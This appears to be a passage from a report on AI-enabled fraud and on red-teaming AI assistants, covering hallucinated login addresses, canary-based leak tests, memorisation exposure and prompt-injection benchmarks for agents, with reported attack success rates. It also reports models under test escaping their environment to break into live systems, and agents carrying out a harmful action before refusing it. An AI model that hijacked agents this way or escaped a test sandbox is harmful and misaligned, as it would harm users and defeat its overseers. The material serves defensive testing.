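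The 62% and the 135 American complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI therefore don't contradict each other. Most attempts presumably fail, and a company that lost nothing has little reason to complain to the FBI. A company that lost money may prefer to keep quiet about it, as Fideuram did for seven months. To connect the two figures, a survey would have to ask how many attempts led to a payment, how much money left the company, how much came back and what evidence there was of AI.

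### Losses that nobody counts separately

No official series appears to count losses from hallucination squatting or data extraction. The FBI sorts complaints into 26 types of crime and has three additional labels, for AI, cryptocurrency and crimes against children. A customer who entered a password on a fake bank page would probably be counted under phishing, whether a chatbot had invented the address or the link had arrived in a text message. Someone who called a planted airline number would probably be counted under customer-support fraud. The AI label would apply only if the victim mentioned the chatbot, and it would group the case with voice-cloning fraud.

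Data extraction is even harder to find in the figures. A tenant whose documents leaked from a letting agency's assistant would report identity theft and have no reason to mention AI. The agency might report a data breach, but the FBI defines that as using a computer intrusion to obtain confidential information, and it is unclear whether tricking an assistant into sending a file would qualify.

The figures may omit insurers' losses entirely. None of the FBI's 26 categories is insurance fraud, and an insurer that pays for a nonexistent dent doesn't know there is a fraud to report. The definition of real-estate fraud covers investments, rentals and timeshares but doesn't mention impostors who sell somebody else's land, so those cases may be spread over several categories.

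The FBI could fix part of this by changing its complaint form to ask victims how they found the web address or phone number, with a chatbot or an AI search summary among the possible answers. The form could also ask them to attach the conversation if they still have it. The answers would separate these cases from voice cloning, and the conversation might show whether the chatbot had cited a planted page or given no source. FinCEN already does something similar for deepfakes. Its 2024 alert asks banks to include a fixed phrase in suspicious activity reports involving deepfakes so that investigators can find them.

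## Red-team tests: scope, scoring and sample size

Fraud statistics count losses that have already happened. In a red-team test, testers try to make a system fail as a criminal would, with the owner's permission, so that the owner can repair weaknesses before they cause losses. Tests for invented answers, leaked data and mimicry differ considerably, but all need a defined loss, permission, a scoring rule and enough trials to support their conclusions.

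### Starting from the loss

It is better to start a test with a loss that the owner wants to prevent than with the model. Testers who start with the model and try every attack they know tend to produce a long list of odd outputs, most of which would never cost anybody money. The letting agency that connected its assistant to a mailbox, for example, doesn't want a stranger to borrow money in a tenant's name. The asset to protect is the tenants' identity documents. The attacker can email the agency but can't log in to its systems. The harmful result is that any part of an identity document reaches somebody outside the agency.

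Changing any of these details changes the test. A dismissed employee whose login still works could open the mailbox directly, and a test that only sends emails would miss this. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers by their goals, access and knowledge of the system. Testers can use these categories to check that they have specified all three.

Defining the harmful result precisely also prevents arguments about scoring. Suppose the assistant obeys a malicious email and collects the documents, but a block on outgoing mail stops them from leaving. The attack failed by the agency's definition. The testers should still record it separately from attacks that the assistant ignored, because only one safeguard prevented a loss.

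### Permission and test data

The agency can give permission to test only its own systems. Its assistant may run on one company's model, read mail stored by another and open websites owned by others. OpenAI (2026) pays outsiders who report safety flaws in its products, and it requires them to comply with third parties' terms when they test certain connections to outside tools.

The testers should use accounts created for the test and fill them with invented tenants and documents, so that a successful attack exposes no real person's data. The invented data has to be realistic, because an assistant may behave differently in a mailbox with five tidy messages than in one with ten years of correspondence.

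Written limits are not enough when the system under test can act on its own. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The test environment itself therefore has to block connections to anything outside the agreed scope, and someone has to be able to stop the test immediately.

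Before the first trial, the owner and the testers should also agree on who will receive the findings, who will fix the flaws and when the testers may publish. The testers should report serious leaks without waiting for the final report. After a fix, they need to try variations of the attack as well as the original, since a filter may block one wording and let another through.

### What the published guidance covers

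The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the broadest official guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Its volume on generative AI covers hallucination (which it calls "confabulation"), leaks of private data and deepfakes. The guide defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so a test that measures only how often a model fails covers just part of the risk.

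Vassilev and colleagues, also writing for NIST, concentrate on attacks and leave out inaccuracy that occurs without an attacker. This is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but it excludes hallucination squatting, because the criminal does not tamper with the model. A team that took its tests only from this catalogue would check whether strangers could manipulate the assistant and might never ask it for a login address. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains another catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, which testers can use to find steps they have overlooked.

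OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, gives more practical guidance. Its *AI security testing* separates simulated attacks from ordinary checks that a model performs as specified. A company needs both, since a model can answer every routine question correctly and still follow instructions in a malicious email. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* is a manual with an eight-phase method. For companies that hire outside testers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* explains how to recognise superficial services that only try to get a model past its content rules. Such a service might report that a bank's chatbot can be rude but not check whether it can disclose an account number.

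Microsoft's red team, which has tested more than 100 generative AI products, tries to imitate real attacks on complete systems. This approach is particularly well suited to testing for fraud. For example, whether a letting agency loses a passport scan to a fraudster depends on the model, the mailbox, the outgoing-mail rules and the staff, and a test of the model alone would leave out the other three.

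Official guidance from 2026 covers measurement more than attacks. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on running standard tests and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, published its own best practices in July, but expressly excluded red-team tests and left problems specific to testing agents to other documents. In August, NIST proposed a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A company testing for fraud still has to decide for itself which losses to start from.

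### Putting a price on a failure

A simple formula connects a test result to money:

expected loss = uses × failure probability × chance that an attacker is placed to profit × chance of reliance × loss per case

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of reliance, for example, is the chance that a customer who receives a criminal's address uses it and loses money. The table applies the formula, with invented numbers, to an imaginary bank whose customers ask an assistant where to dispute a card payment.

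| Factor | Invented value | Running result | Where a real figure might come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 answers | The assistant's usage records |
| Failure probability | 1% | 10,000 wrong addresses | A test of the model |
| Chance that an attacker is placed to profit | 2% | 200 addresses owned by criminals | Monitoring of registered domains |
| Chance of reliance | 10% | 20 customers robbed | Fraud reports or user studies |
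| Loss per case | £2,000 | £40,000 | The bank's fraud records |

A test of the model measures only the failure probability. The chance that an attacker is in a position to profit is probably the hardest factor to estimate, because it depends on what criminals decide to do. If one of them registers the address that the assistant invents most often, that chance might jump from 2% to 40%. The expected loss would then rise to £800,000 without any change in the model or its test score. The bank could lower the chance by registering that address first.

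Prompt injection and mimicry cause failures only when somebody attacks, so a tester measures how often the system fails when attacked. That rate is still multiplied by the attacker's factor, which is now the chance that a particular email or phone call is an attack.

An expected loss is an average, which can make a rare disaster look manageable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €95 million, the amount that left Fideuram, is an expected loss of €95,000. Few companies would treat that risk as equivalent to a certain loss of €95,000, so the largest possible loss belongs in the report alongside the average.

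### How little 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the bank's testers ask the assistant for the address 300 times and it never gets it wrong. If each trial has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians commonly solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for small p the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

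| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, the rate that costs the imaginary bank £40,000 a year. The 1% is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

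The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which testers can easily get wrong. Asking ten questions 30 times each produces 300 answers, but if the assistant is consistently right or wrong on each question, the testers have learned about only ten questions. The bound on the share of questions it gets wrong is then about 26%. Testing more wordings would help more than repeating the same ones. For standard tests, NIST has proposed a statistical method that in many cases estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and has illustrated it with results from 22 leading models.

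Even 30,000 independent trials don't measure how a system answers questions unlike the ones in the test. If the testers asked only about large banks, the result doesn't apply to credit unions. It applies even less to a criminal's inputs, because a criminal looks for cases the testers left out.

### One attempt or twenty-five

A US government evaluation shows how much the number of attempts can matter. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on agents built on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. The agents used simulated tools in settings such as an office and a bank. In each trial, an agent was given an ordinary task and came across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

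The average attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the harmful result) across five such tasks was 57% with one attempt. It rose to 80% when the researchers tried each attack 25 times, because an attack that fails once may work later.

The rise is smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, because at least one of 25 attempts would then almost certainly succeed. The gap suggests that some attacks worked almost immediately while others kept failing however often the researchers repeated them. Putting an average success rate into the repeat-query formula used for memorised text can therefore greatly overstate the risk. Testers should repeat each attack separately, then average the results.

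An average success rate also hides differences in severity. The mildest of the five tasks was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate involved stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. Large thefts of data succeeded less often than average, but NIST argues they still deserve attention because their consequences are much worse. Running a malicious program was both very damaging and often successful.

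Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time but causes no financial loss, and another succeeds 5% of the time and causes a loss of £100,000. Their average success rate is 47.5%. Blocking the first attack completely would cut that average to 2.5% without reducing financial losses.

### What a clean result proves

A failure that testers find is firm evidence that the system can fail in that way, at least with the settings they used. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the attacks they tried. In the same US evaluation, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The researchers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks tailored to the same model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some of the agent's tasks and measured success on others, so the 81% doesn't simply reflect attacks fitted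 to the test tasks. Anyone relying on the 11% alone would have badly underestimated the danger from a determined attacker.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed such tests and found significant disagreement about what "red-teaming" means. They consider the practice potentially valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". That criticism is fair when a company says it has red-teamed a product but gives no details.

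Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. No finite test can rule out such a prompt. They still recommend testing before release, because blocking the attacks that testers find can make a successful attack require more effort or skill than most criminals will apply. But they add that organisations may need protection beyond testing.

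Competitions reproduce the persistence of real attackers better than fixed tests do. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. This result means little by itself, because with an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, even a model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would probably have been hijacked at least once.

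The differences between the models are more informative. Attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others. As in the 2025 competition with 22 models, the more capable models were not consistently safer, and attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on the rest. Attacks developed on the weaker models were less likely to work on the resistant ones. A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones is therefore likely to find few failures, but this is little evidence that the model is safe.

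### Failures that don't recur

Because a model's answers vary, a tester may see a failure that the owner can't reproduce. OpenAI closed the Israeli researchers' report on planted phone numbers as "not reproducible". Under its later reward programme for safety flaws, an attack that hijacks someone's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time.

A 50% success threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it is high as a measure of danger, since a criminal can aim a much less reliable attack at thousands of people. The threshold is also hard to apply with few trials. An attack that works exactly half the time will produce fewer than five successes in ten runs 38% of the time, and the examiner might wrongly reject it.

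An examiner needs about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability p, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials. For a failure that occurs in 5% of answers, that is about 60 runs. The runs should use the same version of the system and the same settings, because a change in either could make the failure disappear.

Repeating a prompt can't always show whether a chatbot leaked real data or invented it. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes reporting to OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' personal and health data. OpenAI reopened the report, accepted it as valid, fixed the flaw and paid $2,000. Uzonyi notes that it is difficult to tell a breach from a hallucination. A different answer the second time might mean that the first was invented, or that it was a real record the system could no longer access.

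Logs can often resolve this. If the owner has kept the exact input, the answer, the model version and a list of the records the assistant opened, staff can check whether the supposed patient's file was among them, even if the failure never happens again. An outside researcher can't see the logs and can only save the conversation and note the time, so the owner has to do the checking. NIST's guide to generative AI likewise recommends logging and analysing incidents and keeping version histories. The logs will contain any private data that leaked, so the owner has to protect them as carefully as the original files.

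## Testing an assistant for invented answers and leaked data

An assistant can give a customer an invented web address even when no one is attacking it, so its owner can test for this by asking ordinary questions. Testing for leaked data takes more preparation because the testers need records that look real but would do no harm if leaked.

### Questions with costly answers

The owner begins by listing the facts that would cost somebody money if the assistant got them wrong. For the imaginary bank, these include login addresses, phone numbers and the account details for loan repayments. A shop would add its refund terms, and a software company the names of the packages its customers install. Beside each fact, the owner writes the true value, who confirmed it and when.

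The department responsible for a fact should supply its value, because a web search might return the planted number that the test is meant to catch. Some facts have several true values, and the list should include them all. If the bank has separate phone lines for lost cards and disputed payments but lists only one, the testers will count correct answers as inventions. The list should also include a few things that don't exist, such as the phone number of a closed branch. These questions test whether the assistant guesses, because it can pass only by saying that there is no such number.

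Netcraft's researchers asked for login pages the way somebody who had lost a bookmark would, and a bank can do the same or take questions from its own chat records. Several wordings of each question are better than one, since an invented name that appears in answers to different wordings will reach more customers. Testers then repeat every question, as Spracklen and colleagues did for package names, starting a new conversation each time so that one answer can't influence the next. The assistant should have the same settings as the customers' version, including web search if customers have it.

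Each answer gets one of four scores:

| Score | Meaning for a login address | What the owner does next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The address is on the verified list | Nothing |
| Declined | The assistant gave no address | Decide whether it should have known |
| Invented and unclaimed | Nobody owns the domain | Repair the answer and consider registering the domain |
| Controlled by a stranger | Somebody else owns the domain | Find out who, and act at once if it is a fraud |

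Staff can look up a domain's owner in registration records without opening a site that may carry malware. An owner they don't recognize isn't necessarily a criminal. Two chatbots, for example, gave out the phone number of an innocent Spanish engineer. Nobody can register a false refund deadline, and only the bank can create a page on its own domain, so the scores don't fit these mistakes. Testers should record them separately as errors that no outsider can claim.

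Declined answers count separately, so that an assistant can't get a good result simply by refusing to answer.

### A hypothetical result

Suppose the bank asks 200 questions ten times each and gets these results:

| Score | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,840 | 92% |
| Declined | 120 | 6% |
| Invented and unclaimed | 34 | 1.7% |
| Controlled by a stranger | 6 | 0.3% |

Forty of the 2,000 answers (2%) were bad. Three invented names (two domains and a software package) appeared in ten, nine and eight of the ten runs of their questions, which accounts for 27 of the bad answers. The other 13 were all different.

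Repairs should start with the three recurring names, because they would be the most useful to a criminal. Fixing them would cut the rate of bad answers from 2% to 0.65%. If customers ask one of the three questions every day and the others twice a year, the daily one should be fixed first.

On the same day, the bank should check the six answers that led to strangers' domains, because one of those domains could already host a fake login page. It can't register domains that others already own, so if it finds a fraudulent site, it has to ask the registrar or hosting company to remove it.

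Sorting by recurrence becomes essential in larger tests, where repairing every invented name by hand is impractical. Even the model with the lowest invention rate in Churilov's study named non-existent packages 1,098 times in 39,969 prompts. It used 605 different names, with an average of fewer than two mentions each.

### Checking the sources of planted answers

An assistant that repeats a planted phone number also scores "controlled by a stranger", but it needs a different fix because the model didn't invent the number. Testers therefore need to save the pages the assistant cited with each answer. An owner with access to the assistant's logs can also save pages the assistant read but didn't cite.

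If the false number is on a cited page, that page is probably the source, and staff can try to have it removed. If the page gives the right number, the assistant misread it or made up another one. If the assistant cites no source, the testers usually can't tell whether it invented the number or learned it in training.

Correct answers need the same source check. If an assistant gets the bank's phone number from a travel forum, its answer can become wrong if somebody edits the forum. Restricting the search to the bank's own website would remove that risk for facts about the bank, but not for questions about other companies. The source check also goes out of date faster than the rest of the test, because a criminal can plant a page the day after a clean result.

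### Repairs for invented answers

The most general fix is to have the assistant look facts up before answering. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* suggests giving an agent worked examples in which a search comes before every download, so that it tends to do the same. This makes a search more likely but does not guarantee one. The paper also recommends controls on the downloads themselves. Software that refused any download without a prior search would not depend on whether the model follows the examples.

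A simpler approach is to ask the model to check its own answer. Raj and Sahu accept that this can help, but point out that the checking model can produce the same hallucinations, especially when it closely resembles the model that wrote the answer. If both models learned that a package with a certain name should exist, the second will miss the first one's mistake.

Approved lists work better for facts that seldom change. Ordinary software can check every login address and phone number in an answer against the bank's verified list and remove any that aren't on it before the answer reaches a customer. Programmers can similarly use a lockfile, which records the exact packages a project uses. For packages that aren't yet on a list, Raj and Sahu describe classifiers that use signs such as how many maintainers a package has, how often it is downloaded and how closely its name resembles a well-known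 one. A new, legitimate package can look suspicious by all three measures, so a person should be able to overrule the classifier.

Defensive registration means buying or reserving an invented name before a criminal does. In the hypothetical test, the bank would need to register two domains and one package name. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) cites research showing that Fortune 500 companies differ widely in how far they register domains defensively, and that nearly 60% of abusive domains made by adding words to a brand's name persist for more than 1,000 days. A company that complains only after a criminal has registered a name can therefore leave its customers exposed for years.

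The owner has to keep renewing these registrations, because models keep suggesting the invented names. Churilov found that models still suggest package names that once hosted malware. Registration doesn't solve the problem of invented phone numbers, since a company usually can't reserve every number a model might make up.

Platforms can protect many owners at once. Besides reserving names that models tend to invent, they can scan new uploads for malicious instructions and allow each name only once across the platform, as *Beware of Agentic Botnets* recommends. The last rule would prevent anyone from reusing a famous project's name under a different owner, but it would also stop programmers from keeping the original name on their own copies, which is normal and useful on GitHub.

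Besides limiting a coding agent to approved packages, a company can run it on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data, which limits the damage if the agent still gets a package name wrong. This follows the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists least privilege among the safeguards that organisations have begun to apply to agents.

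Most published measurements of these repairs concern packages and repositories. The same logic applies to phone numbers and refund terms, but the size of the benefit may differ. After a repair, the bank should repeat the test with some new questions.

The test has other gaps. It covers the bank's own assistant, but many customers will ask ChatGPT or Gemini. The bank can put the same questions to those assistants but can't fix them. Short, separate questions also won't reveal mistakes that appear only late in a long conversation. Most seriously, the test can't catch an error in a fact that nobody put on the list.

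### Synthetic customers and canaries

For the leak test, the letting agency would build a copy of its system and fill it with synthetic tenants. Each data store, such as the mailbox, the tenant database and the shared drive, would get its own canaries, which are unique fake records whose appearance anywhere else proves a leak. A canary could be a random six-digit door code for an invented flat. If each flat has a different code in each store, a leaked code also shows which store it came from.

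The testers then use accounts with different permissions and write down in advance who may see what:

| Where the canary is | Tenant A | Tenant B | Letting agent | Stranger who sends an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant A's file in the database | May see | Leak | May see | Leak |
| Tenant B's email in the mailbox | Leak | May see | May see | Leak |
| Staff pay on the shared drive | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |

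The table can expose two opposite failures. The assistant has leaked a record if Tenant B gets Tenant A's code, and it is secure but less useful if Tenant A can't get her own. The stranger's column tests for prompt injection, and the other columns test whether the agency's access rules work when nobody is attacking.

Sometimes the assistant opens a forbidden record but doesn't mention it. The agency should log this as an access failure even though nothing leaked, because the tenant's privacy depended entirely on the model leaving the record out of its answer.

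The score should count the distinct records revealed rather than the number of bad answers. Suppose one version of the assistant reveals a list of 40 tenants in a single answer, and another reveals one tenant's code in ten answers. Counting answers makes the second version look ten times worse, even though it exposed one person and the first exposed 40.

Testers have to search the assistant's sent emails, shared files and web requests for canaries, as well as its replies, because the replies don't reveal every leak. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents built with two companies' tools often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. A tester who read only the refusal would score that as a successful defence.

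### Telling a leak from a guess

An assistant can get some secrets right by guessing. Suppose it gives the correct birth month for 30 of 120 synthetic tenants whose records should have been off limits. One guess in twelve will be right by luck, so about ten correct answers are no evidence of a leak. The agency can measure the effect of guessing by putting the same questions to a second copy of the system that never held the tenants' records. If that copy gets ten right, roughly 20 of the 30 correct answers need another explanation, and the obvious one is that the assistant had access to the records.

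Apart from the records, the second copy must have the same model, instructions and settings, because a different model might guess better or more often. Random canaries make the comparison much easier, because the copy without the records has only a one-in-a-million chance of naming a particular six-digit code in a single guess.

Models also differ greatly in how well they keep secrets, and a general security score may not show this. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set AI attackers against three models across a range of scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 7.9% of all trials against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in a later set of trials on protecting a secret held during a session, Opus failed in 38 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. In trials on false claims of authority, the order reversed, with Gemini failing in 47 of 60 and Opus in none. A letting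 agency that chose the model with the lowest overall rate would have chosen the worst of the three at protecting session secrets.

A canary test can miss leaks that don't copy the planted text. If the assistant tells a stranger that a tenant is two months behind with the rent, searching for a planted door code won't catch it, so some of the planted facts should be ones that staff will recognise even when reworded. The test copy may also have stricter permissions than the live system, where an employee once shared a folder with everybody and forgot about it. The test doesn't cover theft of the assistant's access token.

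### Measuring what a model has memorised

Some owners also train a model on their own data, such as years of tenants' emails. Unlike a canary in a mailbox, a canary in the training data tests whether training has stored the secret in the model's parameters. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure for this called exposure.

Take the sentence "The door code is" followed by six random digits. The testers add it to the training data, train the model, and calculate how likely the model considers that sentence with each of the million possible codes. They then rank the codes from most to least likely. The exposure of the true code is

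exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the true code ranks first among a million, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. That is the maximum, and exposure falls by one bit each time the rank doubles.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 2 | 18.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits |

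Exposure measures how much the model would help someone guess the secret. Without the model, a thief would need about half a million guesses on average. If the model ranks the code 1,000th, a thief who tries codes in the model's order will succeed on the 1,000th attempt.

*Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, interprets an exposure of zero as no memorisation. But a code that the model has never seen gets a random rank, so its exposure is above one bit half the time. The chance that such a code reaches at least x bits is about 2^(−x), or roughly one in a thousand at 10 bits. A score that high is good evidence of memorisation for a single canary, but an owner who plants a thousand should expect about one to reach it by luck.

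Scores for different kinds of secret aren't comparable. A four-digit PIN that the model has memorised perfectly scores 13.3 bits, slightly less than a six-digit code ranked 90th. Each score therefore has to appear beside the number of possible values for that kind of secret.

A high exposure also doesn't mean that users will see the secret. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a nine-digit canary ranked first among all the possible numbers, yet the model's most likely first digit was wrong. Taking the most likely digit each time would not have produced the canary, though a determined attacker could have recovered it by searching. Exposure is therefore a useful early warning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it for the same reason, since comparing likelihoods can detect a slight effect when the model's ordinary output shows nothing. It also compares the trained model with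 one trained without canaries, to check that the canaries haven't changed how well the model does its job.

Ranking every candidate is slow when there are billions, so testers can estimate the true code's rank from a random sample. If 10 codes in a sample of 10,000 are more likely than the true one, the true code ranks about one-thousandth of the way down the full list, and its exposure is about 10 bits.

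Google ran the test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on messages from millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted phrases of random words between one and 10,000 times in training data of about a billion sequences. The model showed no sign of memorising the rarest phrases. Even the phrase with 10,000 copies reached only 10 bits, too little for their search method to recover it. They used the results to limit how much the model could learn from any small group of users.

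That is little reassurance for a small company, whose data would be very different from Google's. When the researchers trained a translation model on only 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy of a canary produced about 10 bits of exposure, and four copies were enough for complete memorisation. Today's much larger models would probably memorise more.

In the same experiments, two ways of training a model gave almost identical accuracy but very different exposure, so an owner may be able to reduce the risk with little loss of accuracy by comparing training methods. The comparison has to use the same data, settings and number of training rounds as the final model, since each of these can affect memorisation.

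Calculating exposure requires the probabilities a model gives to chosen text, which many companies that rent a model over the internet can't get. Exposure also doesn't measure leaks of retrieved data. A code stored only in the agency's mailbox never enters the model's parameters, so its exposure would look like that of any unseen code, even if the assistant would give it to any stranger who asked.

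### AgentDojo and its successors

An owner that hasn't yet chosen a model or a defence can compare the options in a simulated environment before building its own test. The standard one is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each environment also has attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger, which appear as instructions in the data the agent reads. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

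After each case, ordinary code compares the simulated mailbox or bank account with its earlier state to see what the agent did. The researchers chose code over an AI judge because an instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. AgentDojo reports three scores:

- the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes without an attack
- the share it completes properly under attack
- the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal succeeds

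*CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints the original results, in which attackers succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases and against a weaker model, Command-R+, in about 1%. But Command-R+ completed only 25% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Attacks on Command-R+ probably failed mostly because it couldn't carry out the attackers' tasks either.

Scores from different versions of AgentDojo can't be compared directly. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 security cases, with 560 in the office environment, up from 240 in the first version. If an agent failed in 30% of office cases and 10% of all others, its average failure rate would rise from about 18% to 22% between the versions, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. NIST also fixed several bugs in the original cases and added new cases, including one that tests for the theft of all a user's files. Owners can install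 a ready-made edition of *AgentDojo* from Inspect Evals.

Researchers have since used the same design for agents that delegate work to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, attackers succeeded in 12.9% of cases against a group without a defence and in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent could pass on outside text that the next would treat as a trusted request. Sending outside data through a separate channel reduced the rate to 0.0%.

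Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo makes defences look too practical. Only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, and its simulated data contains few helpful instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. A defence can therefore score well by sticking to the original plan and ignoring every instruction it finds. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require new plans and contain helpful instructions, and they take about twice as many steps. With GPT-4o as the model, the results were very different from the near-perfect scores some defences had on AgentDojo:

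| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI, which filters outside text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT, which can revise its plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's scores of zero are a little unfair, because it can't handle tasks whose steps depend on data it hasn't read yet, and AgentDyn contains only such tasks. It would be much more useful to a company whose agent only pays listed bills. The filter's result is more worrying, because the filter apparently couldn't tell a login request from an attack. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist malicious instructions, came closest to a usable balance between usefulness and security. It completed 53.4%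 of tasks under attack. Attacks against it succeeded in 9.0% of cases, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models and that their environments are still far simpler than real ones.

An attack rate can also depend on whether the agent asks before acting. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack rate of zero on AgentDojo with its normal instructions. The researchers saw in the records that it often put off payments when the request lacked details, so they told it that it had enough information to act. Otherwise, its hesitation could have been mistaken for resistance to the attack. Li and colleagues also told their agents not to wait for a user's confirmation. This makes sense when comparing defences, but an owner should test the assistant with the settings it will actually use.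 If the assistant always asks before paying, that question is a real safeguard, and the test result no longer applies if the owner later removes it.

An attack's success also depends on where the malicious text enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical instructions either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description. Changing the position reversed which model was safer in 35 of the 78 pairs among their 13 models. Attack success against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% in returned data to 74.6% in descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 it fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Most models had much smaller hidden risks, with a median of 1.4 percentage points. An agency that uses only tools written by its own staff can reasonably concentrate on returned data, but one that installs tools written by outsiders needs to test both.

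Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that tests which rely on fixed attacks often greatly overstate how well defences work.

DTap is the largest of the successors, with more than 50 simulated services, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks and the rest test how agents handle ordinary work. Testers can reset a service to an exact earlier state, so they can replay a failure after fixing it. Attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. When the malicious instructions came from a third party, attacks on agents built with Google's toolkit succeeded 55.7% of the time. The researchers had already refined the attacks on another agent, so these figures are for proven attacks rather than average malicious emails. Agents resisted attacks better in payment and shopping services than in email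 and calendars, which a letting agency relies on.

The newest models do better in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which puts attacks into long office tasks. Attack success was 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error for the last two are about four percentage points, so the test doesn't establish which of them is safer. A newer model isn't always an improvement. The rate rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap too wide to be chance. PromptArmor sells security services and wrote the attacks, so it has a reason to choose ones that work.

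None of these environments contains the owner's files, permissions or staff. A model that does well in a simulated bank can still leak a tenant's passport if the agency has connected it to a folder that everyone can open. The simulated results help the agency narrow its choice of models and defences, but it then has to run the canary test on the combination it picks.

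## Testing people, voice checks and face checks against mimicry

A bank that opens accounts online must check that applicants it never meets are genuine. Each applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. One program examines the document, another compares the selfie with the document's photo, and a liveness check looks for signs that no real person is in front of the camera. Voice checks and staff who take phone calls also have to distinguish genuine people from impostors. The bank can test all of these checks, including its staff, by counting how often they accept an impostor and how often they reject a genuine person.

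### In front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, a criminal shows an imitation to the camera or plays one to the microphone. Holding up somebody's photograph is the simplest example. In a stream-injection attack, the criminal replaces the camera's data with recorded or synthetic data before the software analyses it. (This has nothing to do with prompt injection.)

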